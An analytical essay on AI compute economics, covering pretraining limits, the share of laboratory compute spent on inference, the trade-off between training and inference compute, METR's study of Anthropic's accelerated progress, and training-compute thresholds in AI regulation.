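Compute limited the size of training runs. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers typically get around 40% of that in training. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore takes about 70 million processor-hours, or 30,000 H100s for a little over three months. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some 65 times GPT-3's. Another increase of that size would have needed about 400,000 H100s for three months, and no company had that many in one training system in 2024. Orion could not have matched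 the previous jump in compute, so readers of the 2024 reports should have expected a smaller jump in quality.

A very large model also needs more compute for everything after pretraining. Each answer from a model ten times larger is roughly ten times more expensive to produce. Reinforcement learning, in which the model has to write millions of attempts, also takes more compute. It therefore made sense for OpenAI to develop its reasoning methods on smaller models first.

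Those methods improved models with unusually little compute. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero used less than 4% as much compute as pretraining and took the model from weak to strong at contest mathematics. Developers had little reason to prefer GPT-4.5's 10 points to o1's 15.5 when GPT-4.5 required a far larger pretraining run. Epoch AI similarly explained GPT-5's smaller pretraining budget by arguing that extending reinforcement learning on a smaller model offered more improvement for the money, at least until that stage became expensive too.

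The timing at Anthropic fits this account. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* separates the capability index by company and finds that the acceleration of 2024 was almost entirely OpenAI's. Anthropic's rate of progress doubled only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning may have caused both changes, with Anthropic adopting it later. If so, each company sped up when it adopted the cheaper method, and neither speed-up is much evidence about whether pretraining could still produce better models.

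Cheap post-training explains why OpenAI had less need for better base models, but it doesn't explain why the company's research barely changed the loss. To explain that, we have to assume some failure or delay.

### Why loss fell in 2026

OpenAI attributes the steep fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, with automation playing a smaller part. It adds that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

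gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, fills in a plausible history. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and the company kept acquiring chips. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model of about March 2026, known as Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. That date coincides with the bend in METR's graph. About five or six months then passed before the next main pretraining run produced its results, and since outsiders usually estimate that such runs take three or four months, there was enough time for one. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly right, but argues that it should be the default explanation and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

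The comparison with Anthropic supports gw's explanation. If one company released accumulated improvements late, its curve would stay flat for a long time and then drop steeply, while a competitor without the delay would improve more evenly. If AI doing the research had caused a sudden acceleration, it should have appeared at both companies, since both use their models heavily for research. Such an acceleration could still be starting; Anthropic's curve is steepest at its unreleased models, but three measurements over three months are too few to establish a new trend.

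The seven-fold acceleration is therefore a poor basis for extrapolation. Some of it probably came from a backlog, which a company can use up only once.

### How much compute the Claude models used

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and another author of the 2020 paper, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and that many had used considerably less. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), he later confirmed that the figure includes post-training. At $2 per processor-hour, 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s would cost about $140 million. In an earlier statement that Willison quotes, Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

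Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may be exceptions that used more, and perhaps Opus 5.5 as well. Nesov also guesses that both companies keep training existing base models for longer. Some points in their series would then be updates of an old model rather than new models. The almost equal losses of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 are consistent with this.

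Both Kaplan and McCandlish credit better algorithms for much of the recent progress. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it can't see their figures. Nesov guesses that the methods that arrived in 2026 improve models about as much as tripling compute would. Kaplan thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. Compute would still matter, because a company also needs a lot of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

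### Was text the limit?

A shortage of text probably did not cause the flat years, because GPT-4.5 lowered the loss in the middle of them with the text that OpenAI had by 2024. The larger fall in 2026 is also hard to explain with new text, since Epoch AI estimates that the stock of public text grows by less than 10% a year. And a shortage of public text should have affected Anthropic at about the same time as OpenAI.

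Anthropic's compute figure allows a more direct test because it puts an upper limit on how much text a model can have processed. The table applies the 6ND rule to a run of exactly 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Tokens per active parameter | Active parameters | Training tokens | Share of 300 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 910 billion | 18 trillion | 6% |
| 100 | 410 billion | 41 trillion | 14% |
| 670 (as for DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | 160 billion | 106 trillion | 35% |
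| 2,000 | 91 billion | 183 trillion | 61% |

A run of this size could process all 300 trillion tokens in Epoch AI's effective stock only if the model had at most 56 billion active parameters. Nesov guesses that the Opus 4 models had about 450 billion active parameters and were trained on about 60 tokens per active parameter. That would mean 27 trillion tokens and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Several Chinese developers have disclosed training on more text than that. Most of the 2026 Claude models therefore probably improved without using close to the estimated 300 trillion tokens.

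A developer may choose a smaller training run because it is short of good text, since a larger run helps less once it has used all the text it considers worth using. "Better algorithms" can also include stricter text selection, rewritten pages and training methods that get more out of repeated text, all of which a developer would work on if human writing were scarce. Neither company has said how many distinct human-written tokens it used, or how much of its progress came from each kind of improvement.

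The disclosures refute the strong claim that base models could not get much better without a much larger supply of human text. The weaker claim that developers could no longer rely on collecting more of the web, and had to find improvements elsewhere, could still be true. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training FLOP, which would separate the effect of better methods from that of larger runs. Outsiders would also need the losses plotted against the number of distinct human-written tokens to find out how much the scarcity of text held developers back.

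## Is more compute now spent on inference than on training?

Company accounts suggest that the leading laboratories still use less than half of their compute to serve customers. Nobody has measured that share across all the world's AI chips. The compute a model uses on a single task can rise even while both shares fall.

### The world's AI chips

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) counts chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed. By the end of 2025, companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running at that point.

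OpenAI had disclosed that its data centres had an electrical capacity of 1.9 gigawatts, which Epoch AI converted to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic probably had more than a million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Google and Meta together owned about a third of the world's AI compute, but they used much of it to recommend posts and advertisements, and Google rented a large part to cloud customers. Epoch AI concludes that the five laboratories probably used less than half of the world total.

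The rest of the world's compute runs smaller developers' models, open-weight models, recommendation systems and AI for images, biology and robotics. How its users divide it between training and serving is unknown. Suppose the five laboratories hold 45% of the world's compute and use a third of it to serve users. Serving would then take more than half of the world's compute if everyone else used more than about 64% of theirs for it. That is plausible, since recommendation systems run constantly, but it would be weak evidence about language models.

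Token counts don't settle the question either, because the compute needed per token depends on the size of the model, which the leading developers don't publish. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Exponential View, a research newsletter, that all providers together process 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. With a model like Kimi K2.6, which has 32 billion active parameters, that takes 3.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP a second by the 2N rule. The world's AI compute, equivalent to 16 million H100s, could do 1.6 × 10²² at peak speed. If the chips reach a tenth of their peak when serving users, processing these tokens uses a fifth of that compute. With a model five times as large, it would use all of it.

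### Inference capacity and the demand for tokens

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens existing chips could produce. It assumes that Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, about 40% of the world's supply, run only Kimi K2.6.

A chip handles a request in two stages. It first processes the whole prompt at once, at a speed limited by how fast it can calculate. It then generates the answer one token at a time, reading the model's parameters from memory again for each token. Kimi K2.6 takes up about 500 gigabytes, and a rack of 72 chips can read 576 terabytes a second, so each generation step takes at least 0.87 milliseconds. Hundreds of users can share that step, which makes each token far cheaper than if the rack served one person. But the chips also have to read stored data about each user's text, so the longer the text, the fewer users can share a step before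 some other limit takes over.

Epoch AI adjusted this calculation to match 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, a model with the same design. The result depends heavily on prompt length.

| Prompt length (tokens) | Typical use | Capacity (output tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | General questions | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | Coding agents | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | Agents on long tasks | 500 million |

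These figures are for chips sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI expects capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year, while both Google's token count and the Exponential View estimate had been growing about tenfold a year. At those rates, the ratio of demand to capacity would rise 2.9-fold a year. If all 5 billion tokens a second were output, demand would exceed capacity in about two months for 25,000-token prompts and in 15 months for 8,000-token prompts. But most tokens models process are input. If only one in nine were output, as Epoch AI assumes for Google, capacity for 8,000-token prompts would be 36 times demand, and demand would take more than three years to exceed it.

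Epoch AI also estimated demand by extrapolating from the heaviest users. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, and Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day. If every software developer who uses AI daily used it at these rates, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The upper figure is probably much too high for now, because it is based on Apple's spending limit rather than ordinary use.

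Prices are more direct evidence of a shortage. The cost of renting a processor rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Anthropic cut its users' quotas at peak hours. Epoch AI expects that in a shortage, customers will use the largest models only for work that justifies the price, such as coding, while everyday users move to smaller ones.

Later measurements suggest that computing capacity for agents is growing faster than the May estimate implied. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing speed. The first figure comes from an index that also accounts for memory and chip-to-chip communication, where newer chips have improved most. Even so, capacity is growing only about half as fast as token use. The index also measures what the chips could do if they all ran agents, so its growth is not evidence that inference's share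 of compute has risen.

### Inside the laboratories

For individual companies, the best evidence is what they spend. Epoch AI used press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute that year, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute, which was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years, so the full research cost was $2 billion and total research and development (R&D) compute was $5 billion. Inference was then 26% of the combined $6.8 billion. This leaves out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products. Even if Microsoft had spent as much on that as OpenAI spent on inference, inference would have been only 42% of the total.

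Epoch AI gives a projected figure of about $9 billion for OpenAI's R&D compute in 2025, and press reports put the company's total cloud bill for that year at $16 billion. If the remaining $7 billion went to inference, it would make up about 44% of the bill. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* also relays an estimate of 44%, though it may well rest on the same reports.

Anthropic's S-1, the filing for its stock-market listing, allows a better estimate. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) compares the company's total compute bill with the cost of serving paying customers, and adds an upper estimate for free users. The table also includes an earlier press figure for Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, whose listing documents Epoch AI analysed.

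| Company and period | R&D and internal use | Serving users | Serving share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 (projected) | $9 billion | $7 billion | 44% |
| Anthropic, 2025 (press reports) | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | at least $1.20 billion | at most $1.14 billion | at most 49% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.93 billion | at most $3.02 billion | at most 34% |
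| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

The share rose at OpenAI and fell at Anthropic, so there is no common trend towards inference. Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold between the two half-years, but its spending on serving paying customers grew only 2.3-fold, while its spending on R&D and internal use grew about fivefold. The company says customers wanted more compute than it had. Its split therefore reflects how it rationed its chips as well as customer demand.

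Anthropic's figure omits the compute behind Claude services resold by cloud providers, and including it could raise the figure considerably. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) reports that sales of Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud platforms bring in over 40% of Anthropic's revenue. Epoch AI estimates that counting the compute behind such services would have added roughly 25% to Anthropic's total in 2025. If that still held in the first half of 2026, serving would come to at most 47%.

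Spending is also an imperfect measure of compute. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that the filing gives neither the number of tokens Anthropic processed nor the cost per token. In the third quarter of 2026, the company spent $5 billion on short-term compute at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts its total compute bill for that quarter at nearly $10 billion, so about half went to short-term compute. If most of this expensive capacity served customers, their share of spending overstated their share of the chips.

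The comparison changes if "training" means only the final runs that produce released models. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds that most of this spending goes to experiments and other research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. Even at the top of all three ranges, the run would have cost $1.2 billion, less than OpenAI spent on inference in 2024. So a company can spend more on serving users than on training any one model and still use most of its compute for R&D.

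### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

All these shares are based on what the compute is for. Inference has a larger share if we instead count what the chips are doing, because a model in reinforcement learning has to generate its own training data, and generating it is inference.

In reinforcement learning, a model with N parameters uses 2N FLOP to write a token and another 6N to train on it, so a quarter of the arithmetic is inference. But chips generate text less efficiently than they train. Epoch AI assumes that they reach 15–35% of peak speed in pretraining and 5–20% in reinforcement learning. If they reach 5% while the model writes and 30% while it trains, writing takes 2/0.05 = 40 units of time and training takes 6/0.3 = 20, so the chips spend two-thirds of their time on inference. If the developer also discards half of the attempts before training, for example because every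 answer to a question was wrong, the proportion rises to 80%.

Companies also use their finished models for research. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Claude use inside Anthropic, valued at customer prices, grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. That works out to doubling every month, about the rate Epoch AI found for OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents. Anthropic's staff use Claude to run experiments, prepare training data and write code. All of this is inference, but in the table it counts as R&D and internal use.

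If a laboratory used 30% of its compute to serve customers and half of the rest to generate text, 65% of its compute would go to inference in the physical sense. The leading laboratories may already use more than half of their compute for inference by this measure, but their accounts don't show whether they do.

### Do costs rise because the tasks are larger?

Toby Ord argues that much of the recent progress has come from companies using more inference per task. If so, this kind of progress must slow, because a model that costs more than a person is of little use for most work. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied in February 2026 that bigger tasks also cost more, and that the useful measure is the model's cost as a fraction of what a person would charge for the same task.

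In a hypothetical example that separates the two effects, a skilled person charges $100 an hour. Last year's best model could do one-hour jobs for $2 each, and this year's can do eight-hour jobs.

| | Last year | This year, if only the job is larger | This year, if both effects apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of job | 1 hour | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Person's charge | $100 | $800 | $800 |
| Model's cost | $2 | $16 | $64 |
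| Model's cost as a share of the person's | 2% | 2% | 8% |

In the last column, the cost per job has risen 32-fold. A factor of eight comes from the larger job, and the remaining factor of four is inference scaling in Greenblatt's sense. Jobs can keep getting larger indefinitely without making the model less competitive, but another fourfold increase from inference scaling would bring the model's cost to 32% of what the person charges, and one more would bring it to 128%.

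The comparison should include failed attempts. If the model completes such jobs only half the time, the cost per success doubles from $64 to $128, which is 16% of what the person charges, excluding the cost of checking the work.

Greenblatt expects a model's cost to rise in proportion to the length of the task up to some point, beyond which extra compute helps less and less. For better models, that point comes at longer tasks. Greenblatt thinks that when answers are easy to check, there may be a wide range of task lengths over which a model needs, say, eight times the compute to do a task twice as long. Each doubling in length would then make the model four times as expensive relative to a person.

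The charts in Greenblatt's post use made-up data, so they only illustrate the argument. AISI's finding that the minimum number of tokens rises roughly in proportion to a person's working time supports it, at least in software and hacking. Ord's account fits the first reasoning models better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained mainly from reasoning for longer on the same questions, and o3 cost at least $35 for puzzles that people solved for about $5. Greenblatt also allows for exceptions, such as the methods that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably used much more compute relative to a person's cost.

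A comment on the post proposes a test: check whether the cost per task doubles faster than the length of task that models can complete. If length doubled every five months and cost every four, then after 20 months tasks would be 16 times as long and cost 32 times as much. The cost relative to a person would have doubled, and the rest of the increase would come from the tasks being longer. The test is fair only if both measurements come from tasks near the limit of what each model can do.

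### The falling price of a fixed result

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. It has also published a range of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the score, so the average is a poor guide to any particular task. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5, partly because its price is lower and partly because it is more efficient.

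If prices fall 13-fold a year, a one-hour job that cost $2 last year would now cost 15 cents. A customer who still needed only that job would save 92%, while one who moved on to eight-hour jobs at $64 would pay 32 times as much per job. Prices for old tasks can therefore fall while bills for new ones rise. Total spending depends on which kind of customer is more common and on how many extra jobs people find once jobs are cheap. So far, use has grown faster than unit costs have fallen, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

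The technology consultancy Gartner forecasts a much slower decline. According to R&D World, it projects that running a trillion-parameter model will cost providers over 90% less in 2030 than in 2025, which is a factor of only about 1.6 a year. Most of the gap arises because Gartner holds the model's size fixed, while Epoch AI holds performance fixed, and a smaller model can often match that performance a year later. Gartner also expects agents to need 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as ordinary chatbots. Both Gartner figures are forecasts, so they deserve less weight than measurements of past prices.

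### What could limit further growth

Memory is one physical limit on inference, because generating text depends on how much memory chips have and how fast they can read it. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models. 171 million agents would be about one for every 50 people in the world.

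The leading companies' compute also can't keep growing faster than the supply of chips. OpenAI and Anthropic probably had 15–20% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute grew fourfold a year and the world's threefold, a combined share of 20% would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as the world's, and any further increase in what they could serve to customers would have to come largely from shifting compute away from R&D or from greater efficiency.

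Money may run short sooner. According to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026), Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle now invest more than their operations bring in. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's largest compute contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the capacity arrives, about one and a half times its annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Epoch AI still considers finance unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, using Anthropic as an example. But Anthropic signs most contracts 12 to 18 months before the chips arrive, and many require payment even if it doesn't use the capacity. If demand grew more slowly than expected, the company would have spare compute and might be unable to pay for it.

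## How much training compute can inference replace, and what follows for forecasts?

If a model trained with less compute can match one trained with more by giving longer answers, training compute alone is a poor guide to what a model can do. Researchers describe this trade with an exchange rate, the amount of extra inference compute that makes up for a training run one-tenth the size.

### Estimates of the exchange rate

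In 2023, before reasoning models existed, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated that using 10 to 100 times more inference compute could cut training compute roughly tenfold at similar performance. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, Ord (2025) restates this estimate in terms of a tenfold increase in inference, which he says is worth 3 to 10 times more pretraining. He adds that the gains often stop after a few orders of magnitude.

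Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, looked for the same trade-off in data on newer models. The study was a fellowship project with the technical governance team at MIRI, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, but it is not a statement of MIRI's position. Ruiloba Portilla matched benchmark runs published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's training compute figures, grouped the runs by training compute and output tokens, and averaged the ten best scores in each group.

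On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP reached 70% with 111,300 output tokens, while models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude (a factor of 25), but these token counts differ by 1.2 orders (a factor of 14). Both estimates of the difference fall within the 2023 range. On a test of reasoning over long documents, the models trained with less compute also needed about ten times as many tokens.

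Token counts probably overstate the extra inference compute, because a model from a smaller training run usually has fewer parameters and so needs less compute per token. Under Chinchilla's rule, cutting training compute tenfold makes the model 3.2 times smaller, so generating 14 times the tokens would take only about 4.5 times the compute.

A more serious problem is that the study compares different models. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so if the totals cover one pass through the test, the better-trained models used about 560 tokens per question and the others about 8,100. Ordinary models typically write answers of the shorter length, while models trained to reason through reinforcement learning typically write the longer ones. Part of the apparent effect of extra tokens may therefore come from better post-training. The training compute of most closed models is also an outside estimate.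 The exchange rate could easily be off by several times, and nobody has yet measured it by training otherwise identical models with different amounts of compute.

### Where the trade stops working

A fixed exchange rate between training and inference compute can hold only over a limited range. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores flattened as token counts rose, for models from every half-year period in the data. Villalobos and Atkinson had also described the opposite limit, where more training brings little unless the model also gets more inference compute. The combinations of training and inference compute that reach a given score therefore form a roughly L-shaped curve. Developers can trade one kind of compute for the other near the corner, but hardly at all along the two arms.

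Newer models score higher with the same number of tokens, and on most of the tests their scores keep rising up to larger token counts. The gain from each tenfold increase in tokens has shown no consistent trend. These results cover only single runs, so repeated sampling with a good verifier might extend the range.

How much training compute inference can replace also depends on the task. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, and trained the larger model with about nine times as much compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much from a given proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests agents in customer-service conversations, the smaller model gained more. Each estimate of these gains uses just two effort settings, but the larger model generally had the advantage on harder tests.

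The data suggest that training and inference are mainly complements on hard tasks, whereas Ruiloba Portilla concludes from them that inference replaces training most effectively on hard, long tasks. If a better-trained model gains more from each extra token than a less-trained one, giving both more tokens widens the gap between them. A developer who cuts training therefore also makes inference less productive.

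### When the trade pays

A developer trains a model once but uses inference compute for every answer. Suppose one option is to train with 10²⁵ FLOP and use 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per answer, enough for 1,000 tokens from a model with 100 billion active parameters. The other is to train with 10²⁴ FLOP and use 14 times as much compute per answer. The smaller run saves 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in training but uses an extra 2.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per answer, so the saving is gone after 3.5 billion answers.

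A research team with a million hard questions should choose the smaller training run, which cuts total compute by almost 90%. A chat service should choose the larger one, because if 500 million people asked ten questions a week, it would pass the break-even point of 3.5 billion answers in five days.

These are only two of the possible splits. Let C be the training compute, M the expected number of answers, c the inference compute per answer, and k the number of orders of magnitude of inference that replace one of training. Cutting training by 1% saves 0.01 × C, and making up for it raises inference by about k%, or 0.01 × k × M × c. Total compute is lowest where the two are equal:

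C = k × M × c

The best amount of training compute is therefore k times the total inference compute. The table applies this rule and the example above to different exchange rates.

| Extra inference needed for a tenfold smaller training run | k | Answers before the smaller run costs more | Training's share of compute at the best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 times | 0.65 | 13 billion | 40% |
| 10 times | 1 | 5 billion | 50% |
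| 14 times | 1.2 | 3.5 billion | 54% |
| 25 times | 1.4 | 1.9 billion | 58% |
| 100 times | 2 | 450 million | 67% |

Even a large error in the exchange rate between training and inference compute changes the best split only moderately. As long as each can replace some of the other, a developer should use broadly similar amounts of compute to train a model and to run it. OpenAI and Anthropic use between a quarter and a half of their compute to serve users, which looks close to this, but most of the rest goes to experiments instead of final training runs, so the match may be a coincidence.

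The expected number of answers matters more. With k at 1.2, a developer who expects 1,000 times as many answers should use about 23 times as much training compute and 43 times less inference compute per answer. A shortage of good text would shift the balance back towards inference, because extra training compute would then improve the model less.

### Training a model for repeated sampling

The number of answers also affects how a developer should use a given training budget. Earlier work by Sardana and others (2023) added the cost of serving to Chinchilla's law but assumed one attempt per question. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, from April 2026, allows for several. It keeps the two budgets separate, so it doesn't give an exchange rate between them. Training must satisfy 6ND ≤ C_train and inference 2Nk ≤ C_inf, where k is now the number of attempts, N the number of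 parameters and D the number of training tokens. One version of the law adds a term to the Chinchilla formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b + G/k^g

Here L is the negative logarithm of the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, averaged over questions. Since k = C_inf/2N, a smaller model gets more attempts, so the last term falls as N falls. The best model is therefore smaller than it would be under Chinchilla's rule, and the training compute saved is used to train it on more text.

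The paper sets the inference budget at 140 billion FLOP per token, enough for one attempt by a 70-billion-parameter model or ten by a 7-billion-parameter model. Suppose the large model solves a problem 60% of the time. If the small model succeeds on 25% of its attempts, at least one of its ten attempts will be right 94% of the time. If it succeeds on only 5%, that falls to 40%, and the large model is the better choice.

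The researchers fitted this law and a second one, which predicts accuracy directly, to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. When extrapolated to 10²⁵ FLOP, both laws predicted that extreme overtraining would work best, and newly trained small models confirmed the prediction at the scale the team could train. But the tasks were easy enough for small models to solve sometimes. The first law also assumes a perfect verifier, and the best model is larger when the verifier is imperfect.

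Developers were already moving in this direction. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the number of parameters a model uses per token, relative to the Chinchilla optimum, has been halving about every 15 months. Models can't keep shrinking indefinitely, though. In a study by Huang and others that Ruiloba Portilla cites, models below a critical size could not learn rare, complex tasks however much data they had, because common tasks took up their capacity.

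### What a forecast based on training compute misses

Many forecasts of AI progress extrapolate the growth of training compute and assume that abilities will keep pace. Ord cites an Epoch AI estimate that pretraining compute grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024. At that rate, if a tenfold increase in inference is worth 3 to 10 times more pretraining, it brings abilities forward by 8 to 17 months.

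A forecaster who ignores inference will therefore underestimate progress while developers are increasing inference compute. But extending a trend fitted to those years will overestimate later progress, because inference compute can't keep growing at the same rate once scores flatten or costs become too high. The essay *METR Time Horizons* points out that the length of tasks models can complete began to grow faster in 2024, although growth in training compute did not speed up. It predicted that this growth in task length would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute.

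Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for a change in the pace of progress by fitting several kinds of curve to past results and checking which best predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four measures of ability showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models.

Inference scaling also means that a model can become able to do a task before using it for that task makes economic sense. Ord argues that the first systems to match people at a job may cost more than hiring people. If such a system needs 100 times as much inference compute as an equally able model produced by pretraining alone, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. Governments and safety researchers could then study the ability before it had much effect on the economy.

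That interval may be short. Suppose a model can do a job for $40,000 that a person does for $800. If the cost of a given result falls 13-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the model will match the person's price in about 18 months. A useful forecast therefore gives one date for when a model can do the job at any price and another for when it can do so at a competitive price. The earlier date matters more for risks such as cyberattacks, where a single success may justify a high cost.

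### Anthropic's faster progress

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, is the most detailed outside study of whether progress inside a leading laboratory has sped up. It draws on 11 weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data and about 15 interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

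The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios of 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

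METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Before METR's study, Todd had suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an unusually large increase in training compute was one plausible explanation for the jump in ability that came with Claude Mythos. Anthropic's training compute could still have kept growing at its old rate and contributed as much as before, while something else caused the extra progress. But anyone who had based a forecast on compute would have expected about one year of progress in a period when the index advanced by nearly two.

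METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though this is the least certain part of the study. If the guess is right, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one. Some Anthropic staff estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR considered this very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also thought other causes played a large part in late 2025. It warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and so may exaggerate real improvement, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

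Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, said many of the conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say how much AI was speeding up research. METR saw no convincing sign that algorithms, compute or data would hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months, though its view changed several times during the study. The result surprised some experienced forecasters. thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

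### Using inference to train the next model

Developers can also use inference compute in training. Ord describes a loop called iterated distillation and amplification, in which developers give a model extra inference compute, train a new model to match those results without the extra compute, and repeat.

In DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, a network proposed moves, and a search that called the network thousands of times found better ones. Training then brought the network's choices closer to the moves the search favored. After about 1,160 rounds of 25,000 games, the program had a rating of 5,185, far above the best human players. Without any search, it still reached 3,055, a professional level.

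If the loop worked for language models, abilities that had needed a lot of inference compute would need much less, and progress could be much faster than growth in pretraining compute suggests. Ord stresses that it may not work, because most tasks have no exact check like Go's rule for who has won. By October 2025, no laboratory was known to have succeeded with language models. Ruiloba Portilla finds the conditions for the loop increasingly favourable, because models have become smaller and inference cheaper, but public data can't show whether laboratories are running one.

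### Rules based on training compute

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. Under the EU's AI Act, models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP count as posing systemic risk and face additional requirements. California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶ FLOP together with a company's revenue, and a US executive order, since rescinded, also used 10²⁶. MIRI's technical governance team has proposed an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs above 10²³, and require approval and monitoring of any training run above 10²².

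Ord argues against relying on such thresholds mainly because inference can lift a model's performance above the level its training compute suggests. In one of his examples, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP matches one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP by using 10,000 times more inference compute. A compute-optimal model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP has about 91 billion parameters, so a 1,000-token answer would grow from 1.8 × 10¹⁴ to 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. On one H100 running at a tenth of its peak speed, that takes about five hours and costs $10 at $2 an hour. A billion such answers would cost $10 billion, but somebody who needed only a few, for example to plan an attack, could easily afford them.

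The plateaus make that example unlikely with current methods. Ruiloba Portilla found that models with more training compute scored higher at every inference budget, so the strongest systems still need both training and inference compute. Ord and Ruiloba Portilla both give this as their main reason for keeping thresholds. Ord adds that thresholds let regulators concentrate on a few systems and leave most developers alone.

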